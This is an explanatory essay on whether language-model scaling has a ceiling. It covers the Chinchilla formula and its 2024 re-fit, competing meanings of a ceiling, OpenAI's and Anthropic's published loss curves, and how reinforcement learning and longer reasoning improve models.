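# Is there a ceiling to language-model scaling, and what do retrieval and workflows add?

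## What would count as a ceiling?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It breaks writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have many billions of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little after every batch of predictions. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers or finished tasks.

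The usual score for pretraining is loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions on text it did not train on. It is calculated as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and exponentiating it gives perplexity, which is more intuitive. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

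Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data and compute (the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP) to get better results. Models have improved enormously as developers have done this, and many people see no clear limit ahead. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) grants that this expectation has some scientific basis in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from these inputs, but doubts that the gains will keep justifying the cost. The expectation combines separate claims, since models may keep improving because of better training methods rather than raw scale, and further gains from scale may cost more than anyone wants to pay.

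People can also get better results without changing the model. Take the question of whether a leaking dishwasher is still under warranty. A model on its own has only what pretraining stored in its parameters, so it can describe how warranties usually work. A retrieval-augmented system first searches a datastore, in this case the manufacturer's terms and the owner's old emails, and gives the model the passages it finds, including the receipt, along with the question. A workflow splits the job into steps. One model call extracts the purchase date, a date calculator works out whether two years have passed, another call checks the answer against the wording of the terms, and a third drafts the claim for the owner to approve before it is sent. If the model chooses its own next steps and uses tools in a loop until the job is done, it is an agent. The same model could be used in all of these systems,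 so a limit on models need not be a limit on the systems built around them.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to split a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. At the AI company DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

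L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

E is the loss floor, the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, even an ideal predictor can't be sure which name follows "My sister's name is". The second term is the loss added because the model has a finite size, even if it is perfectly trained. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. The exponents control how fast these two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Ten times the parameters reduces the second term to a bit under half, and ten times the data reduces the third to a bit over half.

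The team tested its analysis by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same compute on far less text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

Putting Chinchilla's numbers into the formula gives 0.08 for the parameter term and 0.16 for the data term, so the loss is about 0.25 above the floor. Multiplying compute by 100, with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, shrinks the gap to about 0.12. Another factor of 100 shrinks it to about 0.06. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1 to 5.8, with the floor at 5.4. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the remaining gap, so returns diminish steeply, but the formula has no point at which improvement stops.

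The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the 2022 paper's charts, then repeated the fit. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and B = 2085.43, with exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658. Two mistakes explain most of the difference. The 2022 paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, as the 2022 team confirmed.

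| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Above the 2022 floor | Loss, 2024 constants | Above the 2024 floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 1.89 | 0.07 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 1.85 | 0.03 |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself but diverge at larger scales. After one hundredfold step, the 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.81, about equal to the floor under the 2024 constants. By the bottom row, the 2022 constants predict a loss below that floor, which no predictor could reach if the 2024 constants are right.

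The practical advice proved more reliable than the constants. The 2022 formula implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the team had used 20, a figure its other two methods supported. The re-fit also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute when the two exponents are nearly equal, so one ratio can work at many scales. A scaling law can therefore be a good guide to dividing a compute budget even if it predicts the ceiling poorly.

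### Five different ceilings

People who argue about a ceiling on language models can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The loss floor, E, is the only ceiling that appears in the formula. We could identify it if loss flattened as parameters and data both grew, and if fits to ever larger runs settled on the same value of E. Nobody has shown this yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in the 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the inherent unpredictability of the company's test data is unknown. The floor also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. OpenAI's published losses below 0.8 don't contradict DeepMind's floor of 1.69, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, while DeepMind's figure comes from a general mix of web pages, books, news and code.

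Models could still become more useful as their loss nears the floor. OpenAI expects that, as this happens, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That may be right, but the Chinchilla formula predicts only loss, so it isn't evidence either way.

A full score on a benchmark is a much narrower limit, because a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Once a model answers nearly all of them correctly, its score can barely rise. According to OpenAI, the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Saturation shows when several models score close together near the top of one test while a harder test still separates them. The maximum can also lie below 100% if the answer key has errors or the question leaves out something the answer depends on. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling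 in Language Models*, argues that every task has a reliability ceiling, set by how much of the uncertainty about the right output the available context can resolve. Without the receipt, no model of any size can tell whether that dishwasher is under warranty. Retrieval can raise this kind of ceiling, which scale cannot, because adding the receipt changes the task.

Most people probably take a ceiling to mean that an ability, such as writing correct programs or working through a long proof, stops improving. Showing this would require flat scores over several generations of models, on tests where scores could still rise substantially, while developers kept increasing the inputs. One flat result is weak evidence. When Chinchilla replaced Gopher, scores rose in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, stayed level in two and fell in four. One of those four was college mathematics, which did not turn out to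 be beyond language models. Loss can't replace the test scores either. Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of Claude's developer, Anthropic, has pointed to Claude models with almost identical pretraining loss and clearly different ability scores, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of forecasting task performance, describes such forecasts as still a challenge, even with carefully built measures.

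Scaling could also stall because text, chips, electricity or money ran short, even if the scaling law still held for anyone who found more. For example, if the data stayed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens while the number of parameters grew without limit, the formula with its 2022 constants gives a loss that never falls below 1.85, because the data term stays at 0.16. An observer who only saw models growing could not tell that plateau from a loss floor. Adding fresh data would distinguish the two, because the loss would start falling again if data had been the limit. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, far more than any developer was using at the time. The supply of good text may or may not be that large.

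The remaining ceiling is economic, where further gains are possible but not worth the money. Raffel compares language models to airliners. In the 1960s planes had been getting faster for years, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic passenger aircraft, while the 747 was something of a side project. About sixty years later airliners still look much like the 747. Faster ones were physically possible, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing did not justify the expense and the noise. Raffel cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training costs rise about fivefold each year, and suspects that a model "big enough" for most uses is a good deal smaller than today's largest.

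Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) cites OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, in which cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed (by about a factor of three each year, on the estimate it uses), but they don't change the shape of the curve. Developers might still rationally pay for the extra compute, Forethought argues, because a model's value need not track its loss. If a small improvement lets a model take over work it couldn't do before, revenue can grow faster than cost, and the steep curve is no obstacle until something else runs out.

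Evidence for an economic ceiling would therefore come from developers declining larger training runs they could afford, or customers staying with a cheaper model when a better one is on sale. This ceiling would also be the least permanent of the five. According to another Epoch AI estimate that Raffel cites, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a gain that is too expensive this year may be cheap in three years.

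### Why "no clear ceiling" is weaker than "no ceiling"

"No clear ceiling" means that no ceiling is evident in the range people have measured. The stronger claim that there is no ceiling extends beyond that range, where a fitted curve is poor evidence.

Whoever picks the formula decides in advance whether it contains a floor. The formula in OpenAI's 2020 study had no floor term, E, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as the inputs grow. The Chinchilla formula includes E, which is reasonable because text is partly random. A pure power law like the 2020 one makes a straight line on logarithmic axes, while a law with a floor flattens out. Forethought notes that Chinchilla's measured curve is not quite straight, which favours the version with a floor. But a slight bend does not show where the floor is, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns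 that an error in the fitted floor also distorts the exponents.

Even if researchers agree on the formula, the data may not determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. They extrapolated the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data and compared how much compute each implied for reaching the same loss. The estimates differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit. But on artificial data, even two curves within 1% of the best possible fit disagreed by a factor of 75.

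The 2022 paper contains a milder case of the same thing. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much text a model of a given size should train on. For a model with 1 billion parameters, well inside the range they studied, the methods gave 20, 20 and 27 billion tokens. For one with 10 trillion parameters, they gave 216, 292 and 1,426 trillion. The highest estimate in each set came from the formula with the early-stopping error, which made little difference near the data and a very large one far from it. The researchers also found that the trend curved slightly, so projections based on the smallest models differed from those based on the largest.

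A curve that fits better near the data still can't show where a ceiling is. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits two kinds of curve to Chinchilla runs of up to 4 billion parameters and uses them to predict the larger runs. A quadratic in the logarithms of the inputs has an average error of 0.79%, compared with 1.34% for a power law. But a quadratic extrapolated far enough either turns back upwards or falls below any floor.

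Reinforcement learning results are ambiguous in the same way. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits test scores with both a curve that levels off and a straight line that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both match the data well over the fitted range, and which one better predicts later scores depends on the training run and benchmark. On one mathematics test, the upper limit of the fitted curve is 100% for one training run and about 90% for another, and the paper treats neither as a real long-run ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise cautions that its straight-line trend is a local approximation and does not show that improvement is unbounded.

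A larger run adds confidence when its result matches the prediction from smaller runs. Chinchilla was such a test, and the approach passed, although Hoffmann and colleagues point out that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. The largest compute budget in one of their three methods was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Chinchilla used about 200 times that budget, the middle row of the table above assumes 20,000 times, and the bottom row assumes about 2 million times. Developers are at least familiar with the middle row's scale by now. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家. The bottom row is about 60 times that threshold, and its 0.06 is extrapolated from a 2022 curve.

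## Is pretraining still producing better models?

In late 2024 many people thought pretraining was no longer producing better models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected what employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had told reporters about their companies' disappointing new large models. OpenAI's next model, Orion, matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model was improving more slowly than staff expected, despite more data and compute. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, by the end of the year but delayed it.

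Doubts about pretraining soon reached AI policy. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new AI laws in the United States, Europe and China largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs would produce more capable AI, just as growing evidence suggested that this approach might be "hitting a wall".

One explanation for the disappointments was that developers had already used most of the high-quality text on the web, and synthetic data (text written by models) was a poor substitute. Anonymous employees said that pretraining Orion on synthetic data had made it too similar to earlier models.

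*It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a very different account from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to SemiAnalysis, Claude 3.5 Opus had turned out well, but Anthropic kept it in-house because of cost, using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a company that can move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one.

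Understanding AI replied that both stories could be true. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best service, so customers would clearly pay for a much better model, but neither company had offered one. That seems right, because a scaling law predicts small gains from large increases in compute, so a model can follow it exactly and still disappoint the people who paid for it. Nobody outside the companies could check whether the models had followed the law, because the companies kept the models' losses secret.

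### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's main models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested each base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose the losses on code because OpenAI relies on them most to judge its pretraining.

The table combines his rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with figures for later models from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also includes a Microsoft model, discussed below.

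| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 2026 | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| OpenAI's internal model of November 2026 | unreleased | 0.732 | 2.08 |

This table includes Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The anonymous employees had described it fairly. The larger model predicted text better than any before it, but its loss was only about 0.03 lower than GPT-4's, while GPT-4's was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's.

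After that the curve stayed fairly flat. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. On this evidence, most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and then fell fast.

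METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how fast pretraining loss is falling by fitting two straight lines to the published values, leaving out the unreleased model (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The exact multiple is uncertain, and 凤凰网 reports METR's range as 4 to 10.

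Returns to scale diminish, so steady growth in compute would not produce a speed-up like this. Unless the measurement is flawed, OpenAI must have increased its inputs much faster than before or found better methods.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December, Anthropic published the losses of its own models, from the first Claude model to three unreleased ones, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The values below are from 凤凰网, which in one place dates Fable 5.2 to September, although Anthropic introduced that model in November.

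| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| First unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
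| Second unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Third unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The last of these is the strongest model that Anthropic uses internally.

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the difference may not reflect better models. Each company tests on its own code, and one company's code may be easier to predict. The units may also differ. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and loss per character is several times smaller than loss per token for the same predictions. According to oaoage's Japanese report *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes can be compared. Faisal (2026) says in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes can be compared, which is safer because changing the units also rescales the slope.

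If the whole industry sped up, both curves should bend in 2026. The values in the table suggest a milder drop in Anthropic's loss that year than the plunge 凤凰网 describes. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell by 0.013, or about 0.022 a year, which is nearly the same rate. With the unreleased models included, the rate after April 2026 is about 0.043 a year, or twice the earlier pace. Anthropic's pretraining has kept improving and may be speeding up, but its curve is only weak evidence that the whole industry sped up sevenfold.

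Microsoft's result is easier to interpret because it is directly comparable with OpenAI's. MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and Microsoft ran it on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission. Its loss of 0.819 is well below GPT-4.5's. Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, says it is "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company has therefore reached the range that OpenAI entered only in 2026.

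### Could the fall be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of scaling, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but concedes it is possible, because OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

A small test set makes each value less certain. It affects differences between models less, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually hard file is hard for all of them. Random error could shift one model's value slightly, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 0.1 shared by several successive models.

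Leakage would be more worrying. Programmers reuse code, so the training data of later models could include pieces of the held-out files, or close copies of them, and those models would then predict the files too well. Nobody has shown that this happened. MAI-2 Base is some evidence that leakage is not the whole explanation, as long as Microsoft did not also train on OpenAI's code.

A change of tokenizer could also have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and the published loss values may not correct for the switch. Suppose a file had 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's loss on it was 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer cut the same file into 950 longer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would total 859. The total loss would have fallen by almost 6%, but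 the per-token loss by less than 1%. The switch came about two years too early to explain the fall of 2026.

Training details can also change the measured loss. In most pretraining runs, developers make smaller parameter adjustments towards the end, which lowers the loss, so a model measured before that stage has a worse loss than the same model measured after it. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan lists this among several ways to shift the loss without weakening the finished product, along with adding a second training objective and formatting the test data differently from the training data. He worries that companies would use such tricks to stay within an agreed limit on loss, of the kind Pachocki has proposed. But the same choices, made for ordinary engineering reasons, could also cause an abrupt change in a curve that compares models from different years.

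None of these objections looks strong enough to explain away the whole fall. They give more reason to doubt its exact slope, especially the "seven times faster" figure, which depends on a few models from a few months.

The unknown floor also makes it hard to tell how much progress a given fall in loss represents. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss dropped by about 0.15. That would have closed about a quarter of the gap between GPT-4's loss and the floor if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.3, and about 70% of it if the floor were 0.7. The Chinchilla formula gives a rule of thumb that a hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap. If that also holds for this code, the drop is equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute with a floor of 0.3, and a nearly 4,000-fold increase with a floor of 0.7.

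Pachocki evidently expects the loss floor to be lower than 0.7, since he predicts further "transformative capabilities" when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. If losses keep falling at the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.68 about four months after its November model. This estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from less than a year of data.

### Did the lower loss cause the new abilities?

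Pachocki thinks pretraining was still producing better models. In OpenAI's account, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. The company had been giving its models such problems for more than a year, and the results came in quick succession once it switched to that model. He also writes that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss.

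That last admission weakens the case somewhat. If no one predicted the loss at which each ability would appear, people matched losses to abilities only after the fact. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account but asks how much of the correlation only reflects general progress in AI. Between those models, for instance, reinforcement learning improved and the models could do more reasoning before answering. Some models with equal loss also differ widely in ability, so loss can't be the only cause.

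METR's comparison is also evidence against the strong version of the claim. If abilities simply followed loss, they should have sped up in 2026 about as much as the loss did, but they did not, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. METR has since suggested that differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain why the loss broke its trend and the index did not, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures single predictions on existing text, while benchmark scores also reflect what a model does with thousands of tokens of its own. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

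An older objection to using loss as a measure of intelligence is that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate. If a text contains a common mistake, a model that predicts the text well will predict the mistake too. The business news site PYMNTS attributes this objection to researchers at Google DeepMind.

A cleaner test would take two base models with different losses, give them the same later training, and compare the results. Developers probably run such comparisons, since Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. So even Kaplan, the main critic of Pachocki's proposal, accepts that lower loss usually means a better starting point. It remains unclear how much of a given ability comes from that starting point.

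### How much of the improvement is scale?

Pretraining can improve without using more compute. On the day Anthropic published its curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that he attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms and thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their data.

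The word "most" in McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. He guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with additional pretraining. If so, that part of Anthropic's curve would come from more compute on an existing model. These are an outsider's estimates, but his reading of "most" is correct. Even 10^26 FLOP is about 170 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, so while McCandlish's statement is evidence that compute is not the only factor, it doesn't show that small models would be enough.

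He instead credits algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given result. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Researchers often multiply the compute a developer used by such gains and call the product effective compute. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as older ones has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

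Efficiency gains can come from changes to the model and its training procedure, or from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of recipes and data from different years. They could not compare losses fairly because the models had learned from different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain.

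If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than a doubling each year, which is slower than the tripling each year that Forethought used. The result may not carry over to frontier models, because the largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than McCandlish's threshold, and some methods help more at large scale than at small. It does suggest that "more data" and "better data" should be considered separately. Newer text datasets improved mostly through wider collection and better extraction and filtering, and careful filtering can leave a developer with fewer tokens.

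The claim that "scaling works" is very hard to test from outside. In the Chinchilla formula, a developer can lower the loss by increasing the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D), or by finding methods and data that lower the constants A and B. With the 2022 exponents, halving B has the same effect as training on about twelve times as much text. Someone who sees only the final loss can't tell which of these happened. A proper test would hold the method fixed, train models of several sizes, and plot loss against compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss against time instead.

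The compute figure for a finished model can leave out some of the compute used to develop it. If SemiAnalysis was right about Claude 3.5 Opus, part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability came from a larger model, whose training is not included in Sonnet's FLOP count. Researchers also run many experiments to find efficient methods. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan believes a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Scale could therefore matter a great deal to a company even if it hardly shows in the size of any one model.

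OpenAI also attributes its own fall in loss to a mix of causes. In a footnote, Pachocki credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He does not separate the effect of research from that of compute.

In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) gives a sceptical version of this story. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. GPT-4.5 doesn't quite fit this account, since OpenAI did train a larger model during those years, but the account is otherwise plausible. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by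 an average of 0.04 a year. If 2026 was a year of catching up, something near that average is a better guess for the future than 0.156. A few more models should settle the question, because gains that come from a backlog will run out.

### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

Pachocki expects pretraining progress to speed up. He thinks fundamental advances could arrive in large numbers "as soon as 2027", as mathematical results did in 2026, because models are becoming good enough to do the research. Pachocki's colleague Boaz Barak, quoted by thezvi, summarizes the argument: clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss makes a better model, and better models produce more clever ideas.

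Pachocki mentions an obvious weakness in the analogy with mathematics. Unlike a proof, which needs little besides thought, an idea about pretraining needs experiments, and ideas that work in small models don't always work in large ones. He counters with the history of deep learning, in which researchers missed simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, and small runs are enough to recognise them, a model that generates good ideas could speed up progress a lot without much more compute. But if the convincing experiments have to be large, testing the ideas will have to wait for chips that other work also needs.

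## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning level off?

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning probably account for most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, when its pretraining loss barely changed. If those methods are close to a limit, the gains of those years will be hard to repeat.

### How a model learns to reason

RL works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The training program picks 48 maths problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before the solution. A checker rewards the attempts that reach the right answer.

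Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, so the average reward is 0.25. The program subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which leaves +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. The model then attempts new problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

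The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Some of its attempts happen to include useful habits, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. Those attempts are right more often, so training makes the habits more common. But if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, each attempt's reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

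In mid-2025 Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that RL could now produce expert-level performance "given the right feedback loop". He thought this had been shown conclusively only in maths and competitive programming, where right answers are easy to recognise.

Longer reasoning helps because a model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes. A model that answers immediately has only a few tokens' worth of calculation to find the answer. If it writes 10,000 tokens first, it has thousands of times as much, and it can write down intermediate results and use them later, as people do in long multiplication.

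Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses the charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model, to measure how much this extra inference compute improves scores. It finds that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, an American school maths competition, from about 20% to about 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved at almost the same rate on another version of the test. For some other models and benchmarks, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. Even at o1's rate, each additional 30 percentage points takes ten times as much compute, and the developer pays for it on every question instead of once during training.

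A base model can't get the gains from longer reasoning just by writing more. In an example Ord gives, RL made the model somewhat better at a fixed length of reasoning. It also let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, which improved the score much more. This makes it hard to separate the effects of RL and inference compute in a finished product.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

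Kaplan compared pretraining loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives his figures as IT之家 reports them, with the Claude losses from Anthropic's published curve.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
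| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than all three but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The three Claude models also have almost the same loss but differ by 10 points, and most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

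The comparison shows that developers could improve their models a lot without better pretraining. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL alone, because the reasoning models also used more inference compute and developers may have changed other parts of their later training.

GPT-4.5 also does little to show that pretraining had stopped working. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2025) reports that it scored 69% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 31% for the original GPT-4. The article quotes Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI executive, who thought reasoning was the better use of compute that year. He described pretraining as "waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", the stage at which each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute again.

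### The S-shaped curve

The clearest evidence that RL levels off comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL experiments. Most of these used a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the results with this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that reach the right answer on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and C is the RL compute used so far. R₀ is the starting score, A is the upper limit on the score, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then leveling off.

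ScaleRL, the team's best recipe, had a B of about 2 in one set of runs. With that exponent, a model has made 90% of its total gain when compute reaches three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times. These runs level off much more sharply than pretraining does. In the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute only halves the gap to the floor, but late in one of these RL runs, a tenfold increase shrinks the gap to the limit about a hundredfold.

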